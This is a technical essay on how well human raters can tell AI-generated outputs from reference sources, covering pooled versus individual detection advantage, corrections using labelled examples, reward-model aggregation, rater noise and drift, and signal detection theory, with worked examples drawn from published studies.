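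A person can notice a real difference and be mistaken about what it means. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 native speakers of Czech 17 pairs of short texts each. In each pair, one text was a human author's own continuation of a work, and the other was a continuation by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants were told after each pair whether they had been right. The other half were right 55.4% of the time, a mean signed advantage of 0.11, but several of them were consistently wrong. This is not strong evidence by itself, because if everyone had a 55.4% chance of being right on each pair, about one person in a group of 127 would get four or fewer of the 17 right by luck.

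The pattern of errors is more convincing. Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, but they found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. Among participants who received no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when they found the human text more readable as when they found the AI text more readable. These participants were also right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating.

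A rater who always named the more readable text as human, and who judged readability as the group did, would be right about 30% of the time and have a signed advantage of −0.40. A rater who always named the less readable text as human would have a signed advantage of 0.40. Both can distinguish the texts equally well, but in a group with equal numbers of each, their signed advantages would average to zero.

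Pictures of faces can mislead people in the same way. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, asked people which of two faces was artificial. Participants included ordinary viewers and "super-recognisers", people who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising real faces. Separate groups did the task after about five minutes of training, with examples of telltale flaws and feedback on ten practice faces.

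| Group | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Mean signed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 42% | 15 points | −0.16 |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 48% | 15 points | −0.04 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 54% | 20 points | 0.08 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 17 points | 0.28 |

The ordinary viewers, who were recruited online, did significantly worse than chance without training, because artificial faces tend to look more real to people than real ones do. When most of a pool shares a mistake like this, it shows up in the pool's average, as it did when interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests kept picking GPT-4.5 as the human.

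The trained ordinary viewers' average was not significantly different from chance, but their individual scores varied more than guessing would explain. The task used 80 artificial faces, and pure guessing over 80 pairs would produce a standard deviation of only about 5.6 points, compared with the 15 that Gray and colleagues observed. If people's true accuracies follow a roughly normal curve, the mean advantage in this group, ignoring sign, was about 0.22, more than five times the mean signed advantage. For the untrained super-recognisers, the same calculation gives about 0.31, against a mean signed advantage of 0.08. So the pool guarantee can come close to holding in a real detection task while the typical-rater guarantee fails by a wide margin.

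### What labelled examples can undo

If a rater is reliably wrong, reversing her answers would make them reliably right. But we can tell that they need reversing only by seeing how she answers on samples whose source is known. Cryptographers face the same problem when a test separates many pairs of sources, some in one direction and some in the other, so that the signed gaps cancel in the total. They usually estimate the direction for each pair from many samples, and smaller gaps require more samples. *From absolute distinguishability to positive distinguishability* (Brakerski and Goldreich, 2009) examines how much a small, fixed number of samples can achieve.

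Let p be the probability that the test D answers 1 on a sample from P, and q the probability that it does so on a sample from Q. We don't know which is larger. Run D on one known sample from each source, and then on the item in question:

- If D answers 1 on the known sample from P and 0 on the one from Q, keep its answer on the item.
- If D answers 0 on the known sample from P and 1 on the one from Q, reverse its answer on the item.
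- If D gives the same answer on both known samples, toss a fair coin instead.

The chance of keeping the answer is p(1 − q), and the chance of reversing it is q(1 − p). Keeping it gives a signed advantage of p − q, reversing it gives −(p − q), and the coin gives 0. The new test's signed advantage is therefore

(p − q) × [p(1 − q) − q(1 − p)] = (p − q) × (p − q) = (p − q)²

which is positive whenever p and q differ, whichever is larger.

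A rater with p = 0.2 and q = 0.8 has a signed advantage of −0.6. The procedure keeps her answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, reverses it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tosses a coin with the remaining probability of 0.32. The resulting advantage is 0.04 × (−0.6) + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.36, or (−0.6)².

With k known samples from each source, the procedure compares the number of 1s in the two sets. Brakerski and Goldreich prove that no other way of using the 2k answers does better in the worst case when the direction is unknown. For two samples from each source, their formula is (p − q)² × [1 + pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)], and the factor in brackets is 1.32 for this rater.

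| Known samples from each source | Signed advantage when p = 0.2 and q = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.600 |
| 1 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.577 |
| Limit | 0.600 |

As k grows, the limit is always |p − q|, the rater's original advantage. Weak raters approach it slowly, because k has to be well above 1/(p − q)² before the advantage gets close. A rater with p = 0.4 and q = 0.5 has an advantage of only 0.01 with one known sample from each source, and needs far more than a hundred from each to come near 0.1.

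This correction can be applied to each rater in a pool separately, using one known sample from each source. Rater r's signed advantage becomes a_r², and the averaged evaluator's becomes the mean of a_r². In the pool of opposed perfect raters, that mean is 1 instead of 0, so two labelled examples per rater are enough to reveal the advantages that cancelled in the original average. If the corrected mean is below some small η, the mean advantage is at most √η, because the square of a mean can't exceed the mean of the squares. For example, a corrected average of 0.01 implies that the raters' advantages average no more than 0.1. The correction does not solve dilution. If 2% of raters have an advantage of 0.9 and the rest have 0, the corrected average is 0.0162, slightly lower than the original 0.018.

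Brakerski and Goldreich's procedure reverses answers mechanically, but people learning from feedback may drop a misleading cue without reversing it, or find a new one. Still, the participants who got feedback in the study by Milička and colleagues were right 65.1% of the time, and their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback didn't improve. The link between readability and correctness also weakened, from about eightfold odds to 3.4-fold, and nobody in the feedback group was consistently wrong, as some participants without feedback were. In the experiment with faces, training brought ordinary viewers from below chance to about chance, but Gray and colleagues tested different people before and after, so we can't see who changed.

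Participants who used language models more often were no better at spotting AI text, so frequent exposure alone didn't help. Raters improve when they learn which texts were AI-written. A guarantee based on raters who never got this feedback is weak evidence about a checker who sometimes gets it, such as an editor whose contributors eventually admit what they used.

### Averages over outputs

Each a_r is itself an average over samples, and this averaging can also lose information. In the Finnish Turing test described earlier, misleading and helpful kinds of judgement nearly cancelled in the overall score. One person's judgements can cancel in the same way. If an editor has a signed advantage of 0.6 on poems and −0.6 on business letters, and sees equal numbers of each, her overall advantage is 0.

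Dilution also happens within one person's reading. Suppose a system reproduces the reference source exactly, except that a glaring flaw replaces one output in a hundred. Write F for the source of flawed outputs. For any test D,

signed advantage = 0.01 × (Pr[D(x) = 1 | x from F] − Pr[D(x) = 1 | x from Q])

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the flaw adds at most 0.01 to anyone's advantage. The every-rater guarantee therefore holds with ε = 0.01, even for a perfect detector of that flaw. But anyone who reads a flawed output notices at once that something is wrong. If flaws occur at random, someone who reads 100 outputs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one flaw, and someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance.

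Real flaws often don't occur at random. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes. One was meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive for the rest of the session. The three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so their combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" and was at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

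Users noticed the faults before Anthropic could reproduce them. The session bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. Dilution was only part of the reason. An unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most of the company's command-line sessions. But a programmer who regularly leaves a session open over lunch would meet the bug far more often than the average user. For her, P is the system's output in sessions like hers, so a bound on the average over all traffic applies to a different pair of sources.

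### Majority votes and reward models

Developers often combine raters' answers by a method other than the mean, and the choice of method can greatly change the advantage. Suppose 60% of raters separate the sources perfectly in one direction and 40% separate them perfectly in the other. The mean signed advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A majority vote of the whole pool follows the 60% on every sample, so its advantage is 1.

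A majority vote can also hide what the mean reveals. If 40% of raters separate the sources perfectly and the other 60% always answer 0, the mean is 0.4, but the whole pool's majority verdict is 0 on every sample and has an advantage of 0. Small panels, drawn at random for each item, fall in between:

| Pool | Mean | Majority of three | Majority of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at 1, 40% at −1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
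| 40% at 1, 60% always answer 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |

A bound on the majority verdict therefore doesn't imply the pool guarantee, and the pool guarantee doesn't bound the majority verdict.

A reward model fitted to pooled preference labels combines answers in another way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what such a model learns when labels depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the model. The rater's identity is one example, because developers usually merge everyone's labels anonymously. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by *Borda count*, which is the probability that a random rater prefers a response to another one, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to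 give each response any score.

Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the best fit makes each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its observed one, but it doesn't have to match the win rate for any particular pair. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

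With only two responses, the Borda winner is simply the one that the majority prefers. A third response can change that. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Win rates against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

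Raters prefer response A to each of the other responses by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, and it predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do. Suppose A comes from P and B from Q, and a preference for A counts as the answer 1. The raters' mean signed advantage is then 0.2, a majority vote has an advantage of 1, and choosing the response with the higher reward has an advantage of −1. Each rater's preference between A and B is the same in all three calculations, but the reward model's ranking of the two depends on C, which isn't part of the comparison.

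*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this tendency as favouring compromise responses, which no group strongly objects to, over responses that a narrower majority supports. In the example, A is the polarising response, ranked first by 60% and last by 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a related weakness of Borda count, that adding near-copies of existing options can change the winner. So a developer could change which response the reward model prefers by adding similar responses to the dataset, without any rater changing her mind.

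The Borda result has conditions, and relaxing them can make matters better or worse. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and co-authors that training on human preferences does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. If this means majorities among the recorded labels, the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a comparison with only one label is always unanimous.

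Conversely, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and co-authors for reward models that can only add up fixed features of a response with fixed weights. The standard fit of such a model can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. On that comparison, every rater could have a signed advantage of 1 while the reward model has −1.

Pooled labels also leave out how much a comparison matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for students from poorer families, so the reward model learns to score that information low. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain ten, the average user gains 1.2 points,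 but 80% of the labels are against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit using only comparisons, however many it has.

They propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of hidden context. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the model wasn't given the standard used for each pair. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% when it trained on both. The lower figure for the combined labels correctly indicates that they mix two standards. But developers can't identify the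 cause of a wide range from the range itself, because hidden context includes both lasting differences between raters and the passing moods of one rater.

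## When a rater's randomness can be averaged away

Evaluations usually record a rater's answers under ordinary working conditions, when she is sometimes tired or distracted and gives an answer she wouldn't stand by. Suppose her answers, including these slips, have an advantage of at most ε. She could notice more if she looked again, waited a day, or read many outputs before deciding, but how much more depends on what causes her slips.

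### What wavering does to a bound

Write s(x) for the rater's *settled answer* to item x, which is the answer (1 or 0) she gives more often than not over repeated occasions. Her *flip rate*, η, is the probability that she departs from it on one occasion, so it is below one half. Assume for now that η is the same for every item and that each flip is independent of everything else. If her settled answer is 1, she answers 1 with probability 1 − η. If it is 0, she answers 1 with probability η. One formula covers both cases:

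Pr[she answers 1 on x] = η + (1 − 2η) · s(x)

When we average this over P and over Q and subtract, the first η cancels, which leaves

signed advantage of her noisy answers = (1 − 2η) × signed advantage of her settled answers

A bound of ε on her noisy answers therefore gives a bound of only ε/(1 − 2η) on her settled ones.

Repeated ratings provide an estimate of η. By the earlier formula, her self-agreement is (1 − η)² + η², so

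(1 − 2η)² = 2 × self-agreement − 1

If all items are alike, the 68% self-agreement in the study of chatbot memory corresponds to η = 0.2. A bound of 0.05 on the noisy answers then becomes 0.05/(1 − 2η) = 0.05/0.6 = 0.083 after correction. Across the 95% interval around the 68%, the corrected bound ranges from 0.066 to 0.13.

| Self-agreement | Flip rate η | A bound of 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
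| 100% | 0 | 0.050 |
| 82% | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| 58% | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| 50.5% | 0.45 | 0.500 |

A rater with η = 0.45 looks almost exactly like someone tossing a coin, and the correction multiplies the bound by ten. Her noisy answers are consistent with a hidden advantage of 0.5, but they don't show that she has one.

Some tasks need almost no correction for a rater's randomness. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes how one expert corrected grammatical analyses of medieval Latin documents, in which the same phrases recur. The expert's decisions made weeks or months apart matched in 99.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of decision. The expert, who is also the paper's author, regards these figures as an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to treat consistently.

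The formula can fail badly if the rater wavers more on some items than on others. Suppose that each time she rates any sample from P, she answers 1 with probability 60%. On samples from Q she never wavers, answering 1 for 60% of them and 0 for the rest. Her noisy answers have an advantage of 0, which remains 0 after dividing by 1 − 2η. But her settled answer is 1 on all of P and on only 60% of Q, an advantage of 0.4.

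We can still say something without assuming equal flip rates. Flips can change the share of 1s on a source by at most the average flip rate on that source, so

advantage of settled answers ≤ ε + average flip rate on P + average flip rate on Q

In the example, this gives 0 + 0.4 + 0, which is exactly right. But if ε is 0.05 and the average flip rate is 0.2 on both sources, the limit is 0.45 instead of 0.083. Equal flip rates are also unlikely in practice because, as *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) points out, people find a comparison easier when the difference is large.

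The phrase "settled answer" also assumes that taking more time only helps an editor avoid slips. She may also check something she hadn't thought to check before, such as whether the quotations are real, and her quick answers can't be used to bound what she finds that way.

### Asking about the same item again

If the flips are independent, repetition recovers the rater's settled answer. With η = 0.2, the majority of five answers differs from her settled answer only if at least three are flipped, which happens 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single answer. If the advantage of her single answers is bounded by 0.05, the majority of five could have an advantage of up to 0.074, and with more repetitions the bound approaches 0.083.

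| Answers per item | Majority is the settled answer, η = 0.2 | Majority is the settled answer, η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 3 | 90% | 57% |
| 5 | 94% | 59% |
| 7 | 97% | 61% |

At η = 0.45, she would need about 245 answers per item to reach 94%.

Algorithm designers use the same method when they have to rely on an unreliable source of comparisons. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) gives a formula for the number of repeats. If each reply is correct with probability p, then N majority votes are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of replies per vote is at least

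ln(N/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

For our rater, p − ½ = (1 − 2η)/2, so the number of repeats needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². By this formula, recovering the settled answers to all items in a set of 100 with 95% confidence takes 43 repeats of each item when η = 0.2. A person can't read the same paragraph afresh 43 times. The formula also doesn't cover errors that persist when the question is repeated, or choices that become random as the two options get closer in value, and human raters probably have both problems.

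### Looking at more items

A checker can usually also read more outputs from the same source. Suppose she receives k outputs, all from P or all from Q, and counts how often she answers 1. If her advantage is a, the expected counts for the two sources differ by k × a. The standard deviation of the count is at most √k/2. As k increases, the difference grows faster than the standard deviation and exceeds it once k is on the order of 1/a².

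Flips shrink her advantage by the factor 1 − 2η, so they raise the required number of items by 1/(1 − 2η)². That is a factor of 2.8 for η = 0.2 and 100 for η = 0.45. The following figures are for a checker whose settled answer is 1 on 55% of samples from P and 45% of samples from Q, and who wants to name the source correctly 95% of the time:

| Flip rate | Advantage per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
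| 0 | 0.10 | about 270 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | about 750 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | about 27,000 |

She also needs labelled examples to learn what count to expect from each source.

New items are usually a better use of her time than repeats. If she answered five times per item and the majority answer were used, she would need only about 345 items, but she would have to do more than 1,700 readings instead of 750.

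Rare flaws are an exception. If a glaring flaw appears in 1% of outputs from P and none from Q, as in the earlier example, a perfect detector needs only about 300 outputs to name the source with 95% accuracy, because a single flawed output shows that the source is P. If the checker has a flip rate of 0.2, her false alarms far outnumber the real flaws. She answers 1 on 20.6% of samples from P and 20% from Q, and needs almost 50,000 outputs to reach the same accuracy. She would need far fewer if she reread each output she flagged.

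The two kinds of difference have different effects because advantage on one sample isn't enough to determine how quickly evidence accumulates. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2025), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration*, use a standard measure that does determine it, up to a constant factor. This is the Hellinger distance d, defined by

d² = ½ · Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

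where the sum runs over all possible samples x. For a test without limits on computation, the number of samples needed for a substantial advantage is proportional to 1/d².

Two pairs of sources can have the same best possible advantage on one sample, 0.01, but very different values of 1/d². If P and Q are coins that land on 1 with probability 0.51 and 0.50, 1/d² is about 20,000. If P contains a flaw 1% of the time and Q never does, 1/d² is about 200, because the square roots in the Hellinger distance give extra weight to events that are rare in one source and absent from the other. The simpler rule that k samples multiply a single-sample bound by at most k gives the same bound for both pairs. At 1,000 samples it puts no limit on the advantage for either pair, whereas the Hellinger distance limits the advantage for the coins to 0.32.

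Marcussen and colleagues' main result extends this measure to efficient tests, which they model as circuits with a limited number of logic gates. An efficient test may be unable to see some differences between P and Q, so the ordinary Hellinger distance can exaggerate what it could learn. They prove that for any size s and any small ε, there are two stand-in sources, one for P and one for Q, with three properties:

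- No circuit of size s can distinguish either stand-in from its original with an advantage above ε.
- Given k samples, a circuit of size s can distinguish P from Q with an advantage at most 2kε greater than an unlimited test would have on the stand-ins.
- A larger circuit can distinguish P from Q with an advantage at most 2kε smaller than that.

So efficient tests also need a number of samples proportional to 1/d², where d is now the distance between the closest pair of suitable stand-ins.

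The proof sorts the possible samples into roughly 1/ε groups. Samples from each stand-in fall into each group exactly as often as samples from its original, and the two stand-ins are identical within each group, so only a sample's group helps tell the stand-ins apart. The larger circuit looks up each sample's group, computes the ratio of that group's probabilities under the two sources, and checks whether the product of these ratios is above 1.

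Marcussen and colleagues note that the results also hold for classes of tests other than circuits, which could in principle include the ways a person judges. But the test that achieves the limit lies outside the original class. Its size grows as sk/ε⁶, and for ε = 0.01 the factor 1/ε⁶ is a trillion, so the theorem doesn't show that a person could carry it out. A person can easily keep a simple tally, however, so anyone offering a guarantee about single judgements should say whether it also covers a checker who keeps one.

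### Four kinds of randomness

The gains from repeating and counting depend on independence. A person's answers might vary for at least four reasons:

- *Fresh coins.* Each answer has its own slip, unrelated to any other.
- *Session mood.* Something stays fixed for a sitting, such as strictness or tiredness, and changes by the next one.
- *Lasting trait.* The person always judges in a certain way that differs from other people's.
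- *Drift or learning.* The person's standard changes over weeks or months.

They respond differently to averaging:

| Kind of randomness | Repeats in one session | Repeats in separate sessions | Adding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coins | Averages out | Averages out | Averages out |
| Session mood | Remains | Averages out | Averages out if moods are unrelated |
| Lasting trait | Remains | Remains | Averages out if traits differ and balance |
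| Drift or learning | Remains | Mixes old and new standards | Averages out only if people drift in different directions |

In the last column, "averaging out" means that the variation disappears from the pool's average. This can be a problem for a guarantee about one checker. Adding people averages out her slips, but it can also cancel her lasting trait, which is part of her settled answer, because other people may have opposite traits.

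#### How much of a person's error repeats

In 2008, Vul and Pashler measured how much accuracy people gain by averaging their own guesses. They asked general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one, and waiting three weeks before the second guess increased the gain.

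Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who guessed again after three weeks. If the errors in a person's two guesses were independent and averaged zero, averaging the guesses would halve the squared error. Averaging cut the squared error of a typical single guess by about 10% in the immediate group (from 602 to 541) and about 16% in the delayed group (from 553 to 467), so most of the error was common to both guesses. Averaging improved on people's first guesses by about the same amount in both groups, and the gain was larger after three weeks only when measured against second guesses.

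Far more data come from a Dutch casino chain, which offered €100,000 for the best guess at the number of objects in a large transparent container. Over three yearly competitions, people submitted almost 1.2 million guesses, and many entered more than once. To analyse them, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, split each error, measured on a logarithmic scale, into three parts:

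error = bias shared by everyone + this person's own bias + fresh noise

Averaging one person's guesses removes only the fresh noise. Averaging across people also removes their personal biases, but not the bias they share. After controlling for improvement over time, the researchers found that personal biases had about twice the variance of fresh noise, so averaging infinitely many guesses by one person would be only as good as averaging one guess each from about one and a half people. Even when guesses benefited from improvement over time, averaging ten by one person did worse than averaging one each from two people.

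Averaging two guesses helped more when participants made them several weeks apart instead of at the same moment. The gain rose from 16–18% to about 30%, and the correlation between the guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5. But participants chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

The shared bias was large, and averaging hundreds of thousands of guesses did not remove it. The average, taken on the logarithmic scale and converted back to a number, was 19% too low in the first year, 32% too low in the second and 86% too high in the third.

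Guessing a number isn't the same as telling two sources apart, so these proportions don't carry over to raters. But they make it unsafe to assume that a person's errors are independent each time. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* takes the opposite extreme and assumes that a source of comparisons always gives the same answer to the same question, right or wrong, because people often repeat their errors when asked again. Repeating the question then adds no information. A rater who behaves like this has a flip rate of 0 and a self-agreement of 100%, however wrong she is.

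#### Moods and the order of items

A rater's mood limits what she can learn in one session. Suppose her share of 1s varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and her advantage is 0.06. If she reads outputs from one unknown source in a single session, she can identify it at most about 73% of the time, however many outputs there are, because her share of 1s for one source on a strict day can match her share for the other on an ordinary day. Spreading the reading over eight sessions would raise this to about 95%. She could also compare the outputs with known samples from both sources in the same session, since her mood would affect those too.

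*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of how research papers overuse the phrase "rather than", contains a possible example. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses of the phrase, in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. For papers from 2026, one annotator found 11.5% of uses annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The other's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. If the first batch had been P and the second Q, the second annotator would have seemed to distinguish them with an advantage of 0.044, although both were samples of the same year's papers.

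Mood isn't the only possible explanation, because the batches contained different mixes of papers. When Zamaraeva and colleagues adjusted for the mix, the second annotator's upward trend narrowly missed statistical significance. On 80 hidden repeats, the two annotators matched their own earlier labels 76% and 84% of the time, and most of their changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

People who work separately may still share a source of error. In a machine translation experiment, workers scored how well each translation preserved the meaning of a text. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that a translation scored lower after a bad translation than after a good one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations for a single worker and still 0.12 after averaging 15 workers, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order.

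This effect would look like random noise in each worker's scores to a researcher who ignored the order. Asking the same worker again, or asking more workers, could reproduce it if the order stayed the same. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into independent noise that averaging can remove. The direction of the effect depends on the task. In two tasks with only two possible answers, competent workers became less likely to repeat the answer they had just given.

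#### Drift and learning

When a rater's standard changes over time, she may have no single answer that averaging could recover. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their original labels for a given technique.

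The changes were systematic. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but use of the "liking" technique fell by 25% and use of "labeling" rose by 46%. In 15 cases an annotator replaced one directly with the other. Markiewicz and colleagues think that the annotators were learning to replace broad impressions with more specific categories. In support of this, a language model given 30 labelled examples did slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones. A question-and-answer session after the first round may also have contributed.

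A majority vote that mixed early and late labels would combine two standards. The later labels are probably a better guide to what one of these people will notice next month, even though a simple calculation would treat every change as a random flip.

Long projects can also make raters worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of them also began to give longer runs of the same label, which may mean they were labelling without much thought.

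Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues see timing as the main predictor of agreement, but the later batches also had the longest gaps, so timing is hard to separate from fatigue. The software hid each annotator's labels from the others, but people who work at the same time may talk. Because the study compares different people, it can't show how far any one of them drifted.

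*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) examines how one reader's judgments changed over time. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions in the story, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". Shvets did this three times for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the attempts, on a scale where chance is 0, was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for labels.

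With fresh coins, the changed labels would be scattered at random. In two of the myths, the attempts instead went through much the same functions one step out of phase. To measure this, Shvets cut each text at every boundary from any attempt and compared where two attempts began the same function:

| Myth | Same place (expected by chance) | One piece earlier or later (expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|
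| Inanna's Descent | 8 (6.3) | 30 (12.0) |
| Gudea Cylinders | 14 (8.9) | 32 (17.9) |
| Inanna and Enki | 20 (7.7) | 16 (15.4) |

In the third myth, the functions mostly began in the same places. In about half of the unstable passages, two attempts used the same pair of functions in opposite order.

Changes like these undermine both ways of recovering a signal. When a function starts one piece later, the labels of all the lines in that piece change at once. Thirty such lines are closer to one independent observation than to thirty, so counting lines would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Voting line by line is also a problem, because all three attempts gave different labels in about a third of the text. The apparent flip rate depends on what counts as the same answer, since comparing the order of the functions would show more consistency than comparing the label of each line.

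All of this comes from one reader, who had also invented the seven functions. Shvets noticed the one-step pattern before designing the test for it, and the counts are small. Shvets proposes repeating the exercise with a panel of expert readers and adding a second reading after a short interval. The second reading would help distinguish a change of mind over months from uncertainty in the moment.

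## Preferring, noticing and reporting a difference

Evaluators may ask a rater to identify the source of an output, pick the output she prefers, or report a problem. On the same outputs, her advantage can be 1 on one of these questions and 0 on the others.

### Three questions about the same outputs

Suppose a system (P) writes in American English, the reference source (Q) writes in British English, and their texts are otherwise alike. An editor notices the difference straight away. But she doesn't mind which spelling she reads, so she picks a favourite at random, and she has no reason to report either spelling as a fault. If every text contains at least one telling word, her answers look like this:

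| Question | Answers 1 on P | Answers 1 on Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the American source? | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Do you prefer this text to one from the other source? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Does this text have a problem? | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A win rate well away from 50% shows that a rater's choices depend on the source, so she must be picking up some difference, even if she can't name it. But a developer who collects only preferences can't conclude from a 50% win rate that nobody can tell the sources apart, because a rater may notice a difference without favouring either source. In the study of chatbot memory, for instance, the near-even split in preferences leaves open whether participants recognised the response that drew on their personal details.

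An even split can also hide firm preferences. If the editor always prefers the shorter of two texts, and each source writes the shorter one half the time, P's win rate is 50%.

Outputs from the same source differ from each other, so seeing that two outputs differ isn't enough to tell their sources apart. The difference has to correlate with the source. Experimenters therefore ask people to name the source of a text, or to pick the odd one out of three.

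### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two sources apart from how readily she says so. In its simplest version, each sample gives her an impression, a single number that tends to be higher for samples from P. Her impressions of samples from Q follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her impressions of samples from P follow the same curve moved up by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is her *sensitivity*. She answers 1 when the impression is above a *threshold* t, so

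hit rate = Pr[1 | P] = Φ(d′ − t)

false-alarm rate = Pr[1 | Q] = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z. Her signed advantage is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. To estimate d′ from data, a researcher converts each rate back into its z and subtracts the second from the first.

In a forced choice, she sees one sample from each source and has to say which is from P. She picks the one with the higher impression, so she needs no threshold. The difference between the two impressions has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so she is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). For a rater with d′ = 1:

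| Task | Hits | False alarms | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5, midway between the means | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| Threshold 2 | 16% | 2% | 0.14 |
| Threshold 3 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Forced choice (76% correct) | – | – | 0.52 |

The threshold often depends on the incentives to report and has little to do with perception. A user who has to fill in a long form to complain will report only glaring faults, whereas a company may pay an auditor to mention anything slightly odd. If both have a d′ of 1, the user might have a threshold of 3 and an advantage of 0.02, and the auditor a threshold of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.38. A low advantage in users' reports doesn't predict what the auditor will find. Strict raters report less often, but their reports are stronger evidence. At a threshold of 2, a report is seven times as likely on a sample from P as on one from Q, compared with just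 over twice as likely at 0.5.

Raters with equal sensitivity can also disagree often. Suppose two raters both have d′ = 1, but their thresholds are 0.5 and 2, and they judge equal numbers of samples from each source. If every sample gave both raters the same impression, they would disagree whenever it fell between their thresholds, which would happen about 41% of the time. If their impressions were independent, they would disagree about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both answered by tossing coins.

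People can also have useful information that they aren't confident enough to act on. In the Finnish Turing test described earlier, Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. Under signal detection theory, guesses that a judge isn't confident enough to commit to can still be right more than half the time, so discarding them may lower the judge's measured advantage.

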